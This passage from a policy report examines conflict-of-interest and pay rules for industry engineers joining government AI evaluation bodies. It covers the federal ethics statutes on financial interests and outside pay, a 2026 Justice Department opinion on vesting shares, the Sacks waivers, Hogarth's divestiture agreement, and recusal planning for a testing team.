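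Tech Force salaries were to range from roughly $130,000 to $195,000, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Tech Force Launches to Hire 1,000 Early-Career Technologists*. That is generous for early-career staff and shows that agencies can pay fairly well for technical skills when they choose to.

The UK institute's advertised pay of £65,000 to £145,000 includes a "technical allowance" on top of a much lower base salary. At the top level, the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, nearly half the total. At $1.30 to the pound, £145,000 is about $188,500, so the institute's best-paid specialists earn a little more than the minimum Scale AI offered an engineer with two years' experience. The institute's junior staff earn far less, at £65,000 to £75,000.

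These comparisons probably understate what a senior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic would give up, because Scale AI is not a frontier developer and its advert puts no value on the shares. For someone with a large holding, losing future shares could easily matter more than the salary cut. Agencies can do little to offset that loss by choosing a different route, unless the route lets someone else keep paying the person.

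### When a charity or a company pays

LawAI thinks cost-sharing may be the greatest benefit of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A university or nonprofit can keep paying its specialist, and a charitable foundation can give that institution the money to do so. Agencies could then borrow people they could never afford to hire. The specialist avoids a pay cut, so people with mortgages and children can also afford a year or two in government.

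The objection is that funders may gain influence over policy without giving an instruction. By deciding which research centres to support, they affect who is available when an official looks for cheap expertise. Staff on loan also know they may return to an institution that depends on the same funder. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, wrote to several federal agencies, saying that AI fellows in government might be shaping policy to benefit the funders of their organisations. He claimed large AI companies were using such arrangements to influence the Biden administration from within.

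The critics' concerns apply to Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University academic who worked on AI in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, then a senior White House adviser, brought Buchanan in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Matheny had been the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Buchanan led a project on AI and cybersecurity.

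Almost all of the centre's money at the time came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main backers were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In the White House, Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

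Buchanan replied that keeping the United States ahead of China in AI had been a career-long goal. Buchanan also reported having followed every legal and ethics rule and having "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Buchanan added that Congress had passed the Act specifically to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

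The newspaper's own documents weaken the charge by showing that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's salary and benefits, so the foundation was not paying for his White House work. His connection to Moskovitz was through the research centre he had come from. The Washington Examiner also concedes that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. The case against Buchanan therefore consists of associations, with no evidence of a decision made for a funder's benefit.

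Pay from a company creates a more direct conflict of interest than a grant to a university. An expert whom the government does not pay can depend entirely for income on a developer that the government is testing, and LawAI notes that companies want the contacts and goodwill they gain by lending staff. The Tech Force avoids this particular problem by putting managers on unpaid leave. An evaluation body that borrows a specialist can also reimburse the salary, as the White House did for Buchanan, or disclose publicly who pays it.

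## Handling shares and other pay from the company

An engineer on unpaid leave from an AI company may still be receiving its shares. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in restricted stock units (RSUs). These are promises of company shares, which vest (become the employee's own) in instalments for as long as the person stays employed. Someone who joins an evaluation body may therefore own shares in a company whose models the body tests, and expect to receive more while working there.

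Two US criminal statutes apply to federal employees. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code bars them from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, and § 209 bars them from taking outside pay for their government work. If a company tops up the government salary of an engineer who used to work there, both the company and the engineer will usually violate § 209, even if the engineer never works on anything that affects the company. An engineer who takes no outside money but owns a large block of Nvidia shares complies with § 209, but § 208 rules out work that would affect Nvidia.

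### What the two statutes forbid

The detailed rules for § 208 are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). The ban applies when an employee takes part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that will have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interest. Giving advice or closely supervising someone else's work can be enough.

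A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants counts, but a safety rule for all employers does not. By the same reasoning, a test of one developer's model and a rule that binds only frontier developers would probably both count. The size of the possible gain or loss makes no difference unless an exemption applies.

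Section 208 also treats the interests of some other people and organisations as the employee's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job, and any organisation that currently employs them. An engineer on leave from a developer is still its employee, so they must stay out of matters that affect the developer even if they have sold every share. The regulations let people on leave from universities work on general rules that affect their university along with others, but make no such exception for company staff.

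Some ties to a former employer do not create a conflict of interest under § 208. In an example from the regulations, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency who will get a fixed pension of $500 a month from a waste company may check whether the company obeys the rules, because the result is unlikely to affect its ability to pay the pension. A separate rule still requires the engineer to consider whether a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Shares differ from a fixed pension because their value depends on how well the company does.

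Section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to pay or receive a private supplement to a federal salary, with penalties that include prison. The ban covers only compensation for government service, so dividends on shares that someone bought years earlier do not count. Employees may also stay in a former employer's pension, health insurance or stock bonus plan. The statute exempts special government employees and people who serve without government pay, but neither group is exempt from § 208.

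### Small holdings, sales, recusals and waivers

The simplest remedy is to own so little stock that an exemption applies. An employee may work on a matter that involves specific companies, such as a contract or a model test, if their shares in the affected companies are worth no more than $15,000 in total. The Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002) raised that limit from $5,000. The limit is $25,000 if the employee's shares are in companies affected by the matter but not parties to it. An evaluator with $20,000 of Alphabet shares could therefore test an OpenAI model, even though Alphabet's subsidiary Google would benefit if the model did badly. For general matters, such as an industry-wide rule, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies.

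A spouse's or minor child's shares count towards all these limits. Diversified mutual funds do not count, and an employee may hold up to $50,000 in funds that specialise in the affected industry.

A rising share price can end an exemption. In one of the regulations' examples, an official monitoring a company's contract owns less than $15,000 of its shares, and their value then rises to $17,500. Once the official knows this, they must stop work on the contract, get a waiver or sell the excess. The regulations suggest a standing order with a broker to sell whenever the holding passes $15,000. That would be a sensible precaution for anyone who holds AI shares.

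The exemptions for company shares cover only publicly traded securities, and the regulations' definition of a security does not mention RSUs. An engineer should not assume that a small number of unvested units is exempt.

Someone with a larger holding can sell it, which is called divestiture. After the sale, § 208 no longer bars them from a matter because of those shares. An agency can also order a sale if the conflict with the employee's duties is serious enough. Selling may bring a large tax bill, but an employee the agency directs to sell may be able to defer the tax if they get a certificate of divestiture before selling. An engineer who sells everything the week before starting, to avoid conflicts, could lose the deferral.

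Nobody can sell unvested units. An engineer who resigns usually forfeits them, and one who keeps them will need to recuse themselves, which means staying out of any work that affects the company. The employee gives up nothing by recusing, but the agency loses their help on that company, which may be the one they know best. The employee should tell whoever assigns the work. Federal rules do not generally require a written recusal, but without a written record an outsider would have trouble checking it later.

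A waiver is written permission to work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. The employee discloses the interest, and the agency must decide beforehand that it is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of their work. Special government employees on federal advisory committees can receive another type of waiver. According to an archived guide from the Office of Government Ethics, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, ethics officials often waive the ban for broad policy questions but keep the employee out of matters involving specific companies. This works well for a policy adviser but would do little for someone who tests models, since nearly every test involves a specific company.

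Prosecutors seldom enforce § 208. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, from TRAC, a research group that tracks federal prosecutions, showed two prosecutions under the section in the 2026 fiscal year by August. An engineer is much more likely to deal with an agency ethics official than with a prosecutor, so the quality of that official's advice matters a good deal.

### The Justice Department opinion of March 2026

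Until 2026 it was unclear whether shares that vested during government service counted as outside pay. OPM needed an answer for the Tech Force's managers on leave, and in February the Justice Department told it that these managers could keep their vesting schedules. The department's Office of Legal Counsel explained why in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), dated 3 March.

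The opinion is about a hypothetical Company A, a large, publicly traded technology company with many kinds of customers. It holds contracts with several federal agencies, including the one its employee joins for 12 months in January 2026. The company nominated the employee for the Tech Force but did not choose the agency. It had granted the employee RSUs in December 2024, before anyone discussed government work. The RSUs vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. The only condition is that the employee remains employed, and leave counts as employment.

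The lawyers had to decide whether there was an "intentional, direct link" between the shares and the government service. They applied six factors from earlier opinions:

| Factor | How the opinion applied it to Company A |
|---|---|
| Dealings between the company and the agency | A contract could be a problem if it were large for a small agency, or made up much of the company's revenue. Neither seemed likely. |
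| The employee's power to help the company | Recusal removes most of it. Recruits would also work on separate technical projects, not on policy. |
| The company's stated purpose | Companies would confirm that they did not mean to pay for government service. The lawyers gave this little weight. |
| Other evidence of the company's motive | The shares reward past work and encourage staff to stay. The company granted them before government service was in view. |
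| Whether people outside government get the same benefit | Staff on medical, parental or personal leave also keep vesting. Evidence of leave for other outside jobs would help more. |
| Whether payment depends on government service | The company fixed the amounts and dates in December 2024. |

The lawyers concluded that vesting on these terms generally does not violate § 209. They did not approve every similar arrangement, because a full answer would require investigating the facts of each case. They also did not decide whether the statute's exception for stock bonus plans covers RSUs.

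A new grant of shares during government service could still be illegal in some circumstances. The lawyers were unsure how they would treat a discretionary grant made shortly before or after a nomination, so they advised companies to make any discretionary grants first and consider nominations only afterwards. Better benefits for staff who go into government could also cause trouble. Company A's special leave for public service came with up to 13 months of health insurance, and the lawyers warned that this might be a problem if people who took leave for other jobs did not get it too.

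A company that wants to help someone resign and join government should be equally careful. The Office of Legal Counsel once approved an agreement to speed up a federal employee's vesting, partly because the company had done the same for former staff dividing property in a divorce. But the office has declined to approve discretionary stock options and severance payments from former employers.

The opinion's biggest limitation is that OPM asked the lawyers to assume recruits would avoid the § 208 problem by staying out of any matter affecting their company. The lawyers then relied on that recusal to show that the recruits could do little to help the company. The opinion therefore does not settle whether a particular recruit can do a useful job while staying out of those matters.

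That assumption is easier to accept for someone modernising a benefits website than for someone testing frontier models. Company A was meant to be one contractor among many, and in an earlier case the lawyers cited, the payer was one of 3,000 contractors. An engineer who took leave from a frontier developer to join the US centre would work for a small agency that has close dealings with the developer. The opinion suggests that a company with an unusually strong relationship with one agency might choose not to let staff take leave to work there, though it does not interpret the law as requiring this.

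The opinion also leaves out start-ups and senior executives. OPM had told the lawyers that the typical recruit would be young and have a standard pay package, so they did not consider the more elaborate packages that top executives get. They excluded start-ups because these companies may use RSUs mainly to save on salaries and tend to have less established policies. A chief scientist at an AI start-up would fall outside the opinion for both reasons.

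### Useful flexibility or a divided loyalty

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argues that the government could not recruit from technology companies without this flexibility. Kupor (2026) writes in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone the Tech Force might want from industry has substantial deferred pay. Making them forfeit it would be unworkable, he says, and restructuring it would be complicated. He sees no reason to treat shares from earlier years as payment for government work when they vest on their original terms. The opinion binds the executive branch, so agencies and companies can rely on it, and Kupor expects to use it for other exchange programmes.

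Kupor's argument is strongest for someone who wants to serve for a year and then go back. If a rule costs an engineer several hundred thousand dollars, the job would mostly attract people who are already rich or who have few shares to lose. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Kupor as willing to accept "some modicum of risk" for the benefits, provided that the government can contain it. Kupor also said that OPM would not put people from companies in a position to make purchasing decisions.

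Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, thinks the real danger is § 208. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, he objects to people advising the government on AI while they own AI stock, and says the Bush White House would have refused to allow this. He also doubts that anyone can know how easy recusal will be before knowing what the recruits will do.

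Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objects to the whole arrangement. The government had pushed out thousands of its own technologists, and Brown asks why it should replace them with people who may still be beholden to a company. Brown argues that people from industry should leave their jobs before working for the government, because otherwise they might steer its decisions to benefit their employer.

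Neither critic really disputes the lawyers' reading of § 209, which seems reasonable. If Company A would have delivered the same shares on the same dates to someone on parental leave, it is hard to call the shares a government salary. But Kupor's description of them as already earned is too simple, because the employee gets them only by remaining an employee. The opinion lists keeping staff as one of the shares' purposes and quotes a court ruling that RSUs align employees' financial incentives with their company's. That alignment is what worries Painter and Brown. The law deals with it through § 208, but OPM asked the lawyers to assume that § 208 had already been addressed.

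### What $360,000 of shares looks like in practice

Suppose a company followed the pattern in the opinion and granted an engineer $360,000 of RSUs in December 2024. At a share price of $100, that is 3,600 units, which vest in 12 quarterly instalments of 300. The engineer works for the government throughout 2026. Four instalments vest before the government job, four during it, and four in 2027.

| | At the grant price of $100 | If the price doubles to $200 |
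|---|---|---|
| One quarterly instalment | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Four instalments during 2026 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Eight unvested instalments at the start of 2026 | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Change in their value if the share price moves 10% | $24,000 | $48,000 |

At the grant price, the shares that vest in 2026 are worth $120,000, nearly as much as the lowest Tech Force salary of about $130,000. If the price doubles before the first of that year's instalments vests, the engineer receives $240,000 in shares, more than the programme's top salary of about $195,000. The increase does not change the answer under § 209, because the company still delivers 1,200 shares and did not decide to pay more. But it doubles the amount the engineer could gain or lose depending on how the company does, so recusal becomes more important as the price rises.

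Selling each instalment as it vests would help only a little. A single instalment is worth twice the $15,000 limit at the grant price, and four times the limit if the price doubles. Even if the engineer sold every share the day it vested, they would still have the unvested shares and a job at the company, so they would have to stay out of matters involving the company all year.

The last four instalments give the engineer a reason to return to the company. If the engineer resigns from the company at the end of 2026 to stay in government, they will normally forfeit the 2027 shares, worth $120,000 at the grant price or $240,000 at the doubled price. An agency that hopes to keep someone beyond their leave should ask early about the vesting schedule.

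### Shares in a private company

The same holding is harder to deal with if the company is private. The exemptions for small shareholdings do not apply, so even $5,000 of vested shares in a private developer can keep an evaluator from working on its models. The shares are not traded on a stock exchange, so to become independent of the developer, the evaluator has to find a buyer or wait for the company to arrange a sale, and often needs the company's permission to sell.

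The value of the shares is also uncertain until someone makes a large purchase. Axios (2025) reported that Meta had finalised a deal to pay around $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which implies a value of about $31 billion for the whole company. Unlike a Microsoft shareholder, an engineer who left Scale AI for government before the deal could not have looked up the price of their shares.

The deal also makes it harder to tell which companies' affairs could affect an investment in Scale AI. Meta became a part-owner, and Scale AI had customers such as Google and OpenAI. A bad test result for an OpenAI model would probably affect Scale AI too indirectly to count under § 208, but a rule on how developers must obtain training data could affect it directly. An ethics official would need to understand the business to tell these cases apart.

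The holder also cannot rely much on the Justice Department opinion, because it excluded start-ups. Company A's employee only had to stay employed for the units to vest, but some private companies' units vest only if the company is sold or lists its shares. If the company listed its shares while the engineer was in government, the engineer could receive several years' worth of shares at once.

### David Sacks's waivers

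The most disputed American waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as a special government employee, so § 209 did not bar his investment firm, Craft Ventures, from continuing to pay him. Section 208 did apply, and his work could affect many of the companies he and the firm had invested in.

Before taking the job, Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto-related assets, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks personally. According to Fortune (2025), they kept stakes in several companies, including the crypto custody firm BitGo (about 2.5% of Sacks's assets) and the Bitcoin developer Lightning Labs (about 1.1%).

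On 5 March 2025 the White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver for his remaining crypto holdings. As quoted by The Lever, it covered matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", so Sacks could help write crypto policy that affected his own investments along with everyone else's. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that the White House acknowledged this possibility. The White House reasoned that Sacks's private crypto holdings were too small a share of his total investments, at under 3.8%, to affect his integrity.

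A percentage is a lenient test for a very rich person. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 3.8% would be $38 million, while an ordinary official with $16,000 of shares in a single company needs a waiver to work on that company's contract. Neither the total value of Sacks's investments nor his financial disclosure form was public, so outsiders could not check the percentage.

The White House posted a second memo, on AI, in June 2025. Axios reported that Sacks was apparently selling his holdings in large AI and cloud companies such as xAI and Meta. But he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story. That December, Sacks helped shape an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Kathleen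 Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the memos "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. She thought they lacked an objective analysis of his conflicts of interest and were meant to let him profit from the job.

Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that public service had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Warren had earlier pointed out that the crypto waiver recorded only that the White House had consulted the office, and left the decision to the White House. Trump had fired the office's director about a month before that waiver.

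The sales were real and expensive, and they count against the charge that Sacks took the job to get richer, but they don't settle whether the investments he kept could have influenced his advice. The figure of 400 doesn't help much either, because it includes firms with only loose ties to AI and leaves out what the stakes were worth. A waiver for general matters covers most of a policy adviser's job.

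Sacks's part-time status caused a separate dispute. In a September 2025 letter, Senator Warren and seven other members of Congress asked how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft Ventures said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. McDonald (2026) reports in *US Crypto Czar Steps Down, Transitions to Broader Advisory Role* that Sacks left the post in March 2026 after reaching the limit and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

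### Ian Hogarth's agreement in Britain

The British government was stricter with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who in June 2023 became chair of the taskforce that grew into the UK institute. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) sets out the terms he agreed with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. He had invested in four companies whose business fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI.

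Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his shares in Faculty, although the department did not think Faculty's work overlapped with the taskforce's. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share inside information from the job with outside businesses.

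The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, regardless of their value at the time of sale. This works well for private shares that may take months to sell, because Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened to the companies after taking office, including anything the government did. If the engineer in the RSU example had accepted the same condition, and the share price had doubled just after they started work, they would have kept the first $120,000 from that year's shares and given up the other $120,000.

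Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also agreed not to hold any direct economic interest in those companies, except as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. The published terms contain no details of how Plural kept him out of these investment decisions.

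Hogarth's agreement was stricter than Sacks's waivers in one important respect, since Hogarth had to give up any gain from the AI companies closest to the job, while Sacks could keep some crypto investments and still work on crypto policy. The British document is also public and fairly easy to follow. But it omits the size of Hogarth's holdings, the buyers and the dates of the sales, so outsiders have to take the department's word that the terms were carried out.

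## Deciding what work the newcomer must stay out of

An engineer who has resigned from an AI developer and sold all their shares in it usually has no remaining financial interest covered by § 208. But they may have spent the past three years building the model their new team is about to test. A separate American ethics rule, on impartiality, addresses that kind of tie by keeping newcomers away from some of their former employer's business for a year.

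### The one-year rule

The regulation *Personal and business relationships* (5 C.F.R. § 2635.502, 2025) gives federal employees a "covered relationship" with anyone they worked for in the past year, including as a consultant or contractor. If that company is a party to a matter, or represents a party, the employee must consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. If so, they must stay out of the matter unless the agency authorises them to take part.

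The old job doesn't always raise such doubts. In one of the regulation's examples, a Defense Department employee is testing a contractor's avionics when the contractor's human resources division hires the employee's adult child. The employee may keep testing them because the child's work has nothing to do with the avionics. By the same reasoning, someone who ran a developer's payroll system has a better case for being allowed to test its models than someone who trained them.

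The year starts when the person resigns from the company, not when they join the government. An engineer who spends ten months elsewhere in between, roughly as Jason Liang did in Congress, arrives with about two months left. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, a set of guides for ethics officials, the covered relationship also lasts as long as the company still owes the person a bonus or severance payment, which can prolong the restriction.

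Employees make the first judgement themselves, but an official whom the agency has designated can overrule them in either direction. This official can also let someone take part despite reasonable doubts about their impartiality, if the government's need for their help outweighs those doubts. The official may consider:

- the nature of the relationship
- how much the outcome would affect the company's finances
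- how important the employee's role is and how much discretion it involves
- how sensitive the matter is
- how hard it would be to give the work to someone else
- whether a change in the employee's duties would reduce the doubts.

The employee's reputation for honesty does not count in the official's decision. The official has to put the authorisation in writing only if the employee asks. Once authorised, the employee can't withdraw from the work on the same grounds, so an engineer who would rather not test former colleagues' work should say so before the official authorises it.

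Two of the regulation's examples suggest how an official might decide. A new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably could not join an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage they had just left, but might be allowed to review one of the firm's routine filings. A tax official whose child takes a job at a company under audit might be allowed to finish the audit, because the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows the case, and others will review the result. Testing whether a former employer's unreleased model can help make a biological weapon looks much more like the investigation than the filing.

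President Biden's ethics pledge set a longer bar for political appointees, keeping them out of their former employers' matters for two years. President Trump rescinded it on returning to office and did not replace it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*. The change matters more for policy posts than for testing jobs, because the pledge never applied to career staff.

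Agencies can also set stricter rules than the general one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule, *Restriction on participating in matters involving covered entities* in the Code of Federal Regulations, omits the reasonable-person test. Employees must stay out of any matter to which a recent employer is a party, unless the bureau authorises them to take part. If an evaluation body adopted a similar rule, newcomers would not have to make the awkward judgement of whether a reasonable person would question their impartiality.

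### The longer bar after an unusual leaving payment

A large departure payment from the company can double the length of the bar. Under § 2635.503, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Overview* of the impartiality rules, for two years after receiving a "covered payment" a government employee must stay out of matters to which the former employer is a party. A payment is covered if it is worth more than $10,000 and the company decided to make it after learning that the person might be going into government. Ordinary severance under a written plan does not count if the plan treats people entering government no better than anyone else. Without a written plan, the company can show that it has a history of making similar payments to other departing employees.

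In the regulation's example, a small company's vice president becomes an ambassador and receives the usual severance, plus $50,000 that the board voted to pay as a thank-you. Only the $50,000 is a covered payment.

This rule can apply to an engineer who is trying to avoid a conflict of interest. A company might speed up the vesting of an engineer's shares so that the engineer can sell them all before starting the government job. The Office of Government Ethics warns that accelerated vesting worth more than $10,000 may be a covered payment. An engineer with $240,000 of unvested shares could therefore remove the financial conflict but face a two-year bar instead of a one-year bar. The longer bar does not apply if the company speeds up vesting for everyone who leaves.

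It is also harder to lift. The head of the agency, or a delegate, can waive it only in writing and only if the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt the employee's impartiality. An evaluation body's need for the engineer, however great, is not a valid reason for a waiver.

### One company's model or the whole industry

Both bars apply only to a "particular matter involving specific parties". The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* explains that this term generally covers matters such as contracts, investigations and court cases, and excludes most rulemaking. In an example from the regulations, someone who received a covered payment from a coal company may not help decide whether that company must restore a particular mining site, but may help draft a law on restoring all coal mines.

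The financial-interest rules cover more work, because § 208 also applies to regulations aimed at a single industry. An engineer who owns a lot of stock in a developer may therefore have to stay out of writing a rule for frontier developers, while a colleague who left the same company last week with no shares can write it.

None of the regulation's examples involves an AI model, but two involve Defense Department employees testing a company's products, and both treat the tests as matters to which the impartiality rule could apply. Tests of AI models would very probably count too. For a newcomer who left a developer within the past year, the main tasks of an evaluation body divide like this:

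| Task | Does the one-year rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Testing the former employer's model | Yes |
| Testing a rival's model by itself | Not automatically, because the former employer is not a party |
| Ranking several models, including the former employer's | Probably, for the whole ranking |
| Writing a testing standard for the industry | No |
| Choosing a test supplier | Yes, if the former employer is bidding |

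The entries for rankings and suppliers follow from an example about office space. A government employee is buying a restaurant from a property developer who has also offered to lease offices to the employee's agency. The employee should not judge the developer's offer or any competitor's, since marking down a competitor would help the developer just as much. A newcomer who scored only the other companies' models in a ranking would be in the same position.

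It is less clear what to do when the former employer's models are used only for comparison, as the strongest US models were in the assessment of Kimi K3. An evaluator who had just left one of the American developers would have been comparing a competitor's model with their old colleagues' work, even though the report was about Moonshot AI.

Testing a rival's model by itself is the more serious gap. A newcomer who wants their old company to do well could test a rival's model more harshly than usual. The regulation has a catch-all that lets employees raise any other circumstance that might cast doubt on their impartiality, but it depends on the employee to speak up. Supervisors may also decline to assign someone work because of how it would look, even if no rule requires this.

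Exempting work on standards from the rule is easier to defend. A standard applies to every company, and competitors can object to a draft that favours one of them. Banning newcomers from this work would exclude most people who know how to test a frontier model from writing guidance on it. But this defence is weaker in AI than in an industry with thousands of firms, because if only five or six developers make the most capable models, the choice of benchmark can help one of them a good deal. That choice will also affect many more tests than a single biased evaluation would.

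Standards work can also bring the newcomer back into contact with the old employer. NIST runs an AI consortium in which outside organisations help prepare early drafts of testing standards. A newcomer could probably work on a draft alongside former colleagues, but not negotiate the old company's membership agreement, because that agreement has specific parties.

### A team of ten

In this invented example, a team has ten evaluators. Four test cyber abilities, three test biological abilities and three try to break safeguards. The team has testing agreements with five developers, A to E. One of the cyber testers and two of the three safeguards testers left Developer A within the past year.

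The table compares the one-year rule, assuming no special authorisations, to a stricter policy that keeps the three away from anything that could help or hurt Developer A.

| Task | Evaluators left under the one-year rule | Safeguards testers among them | Evaluators left under the stricter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test Developer A's model | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Test a model from B, C, D or E | 10 | 3 | 7 |
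| Rank all five developers' models | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Write a testing guideline | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Choose a test supplier (A is not bidding) | 10 | 3 | 7 |

Suppose a full test takes the whole team three weeks. If the work could be divided evenly, seven people would need 30 days, the entire access period in Executive Order 14409. But specialists can't easily replace one another. If breaking a model's safeguards takes three people two weeks, the one remaining safeguards tester would need six weeks, and the team would lose access to the model before the tester finished.

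The amount of work the newcomers miss each year depends mostly on how broadly the team applies the recusal. If each developer submits two models a year, the team runs ten tests, which take 300 person-weeks. Under the one-year rule, the three newcomers miss Developer A's two tests, which is 18 person-weeks, or 6% of the total, and they can spend that time on something else. Under the stricter policy, they miss all ten tests, or 30% of the total, and the government would be paying three scarce specialists who have almost no evaluation work to do.

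The stricter policy closes the gap for rivals' models and is easy to explain to a sceptical competitor. Paul Christiano accepted similar terms when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. But a current board member has a much stronger tie than someone who has resigned, so his terms would be a harsh default for newcomers.

A manager can reduce the work lost to these restrictions before anyone needs an exception. If the three newcomers had come from A, B and C instead of all from A, nine people could have worked on each of those companies' tests. The ranking of all five would have been the only work that all three had to stay out of. Newcomers can also improve the tools that the team uses on every model, and teach colleagues general techniques for getting past safeguards. Advising colleagues on Developer A's particular weaknesses would probably count as taking part in the test, so the agency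 would have to authorise it first.

If the team still can't manage, the designated official could authorise one of the two safeguards testers to help with Developer A's model. The difficulty of replacing them is a legitimate reason to do so, and the official can limit their duties. Letting the newcomer run attacks that someone else has chosen would be safer than letting them decide which attacks to try and when to give up. However, a former insider would be most useful for deciding what to try next.

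One year is also a crude limit for this work. A developer may take longer than that to turn an engineer's work into a released model, so an engineer could wait out a one-year bar and still test a system they helped build. But the engineer's knowledge of the company's methods goes out of date quickly, so the bar deprives the government of their help while that knowledge is freshest. To keep newcomers from testing their own work, an evaluation body could also ask which unreleased projects they worked on and keep them off those models for as long as necessary.

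### When the old employer supplies most of the developers

The rule works poorly for a data-labelling company. In a February 2024 press release, Scale AI named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among its customers and claimed partnerships with "every major model builder". Google was also a customer. So four of the five developers known to have testing agreements with the US centre have bought from Scale AI at some point.

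Read narrowly, the rule would let an engineer who left Scale AI last month test any Scale AI customer's model, because Scale AI is not a party to the test. The engineer might have written the guide that taught human raters how to judge the answers of the model being tested. If the agency treated every customer as a former employer, the engineer would be barred from testing almost any model for a year, even those from companies they had never dealt with.

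A sensible middle course is to look at the engineer's own projects. The rule already covers anyone the employee worked for as a contractor or consultant, and an ethics official might apply it to a customer whose project the engineer ran from day to day. Even if the official read the rule more narrowly, a supervisor could keep the engineer from working on models for which the engineer had supplied data or ratings. The engineer would need to list these projects on arrival, and might first have to check whether the customer's contract allows it.

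Scale AI has also sold testing to the government. In its 2024 release, the company announced a partnership with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to create a framework for testing large language models. Scale AI was to build benchmarks for military tasks, such as organising the findings of reports written after an operation, and the results would help identify models ready for military use. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes this as a one-year contract. Scale AI's customers included companies whose models the Pentagon might want to use, so its tests could help or hurt some of its own customers.

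In February 2025, Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute agreed to work on joint test criteria. Scale AI's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab, was to lead the company's share of the work. FedScoop reports that the tests would cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Scale AI argued that without outside testers, governments would have to spend time and money on their own testing facilities and still could not meet demand. It is unclear whether the agreement remained in effect after the institute's name and mission changed later that year.

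The impartiality rule would have kept an institute employee who had recently left Scale AI out of negotiating or managing that agreement, and probably out of writing the joint criteria with former colleagues. But it would not have applied to Scale AI's own staff, who were not federal employees. An engineer who moved to the institute could have faced more restrictions than one who stayed at Scale AI and tested customers' models. Recusing individuals would not have addressed the larger conflict of Scale AI testing its own customers. The institute would have had to do that in the agreement, for example by requiring Scale AI to disclose which of the companies it tested were also its customers.

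Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, but the purchase does not make Meta a former employer of an engineer who worked at Scale AI, so the one-year rule does not automatically keep that engineer away from Meta's models. A reasonable person might still doubt the engineer's impartiality, especially if they left after the deal and worked on Meta's projects. Other developers might also object to having their models tested by someone from a company that a competitor partly owns. Someone who left Scale AI before the deal and sold their shares has a much weaker connection to Meta.

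Two people from the same employer can need quite different restrictions. A Scale AI engineer who spent the last year on a Pentagon product could probably start testing most developers' models immediately, but should stay out of any decision to buy tests from Scale AI. A colleague who spent the year collecting ratings for OpenAI should stay out of those decisions and also wait a while before testing OpenAI's models.

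### Friends, methods and beliefs

A newcomer may need to stay out of some work because of a friendship, even when no contract or salary is involved. In the regulation's clearest example, a Defense Department employee leads the testing of a new jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes the engine and is responsible for promoting it. Friendship does not create a covered relationship, but the employee could reasonably conclude that they should step aside. An evaluator whose closest friend leads the launch of a new model is in almost the same situation, and no one-year limit applies to friendship.

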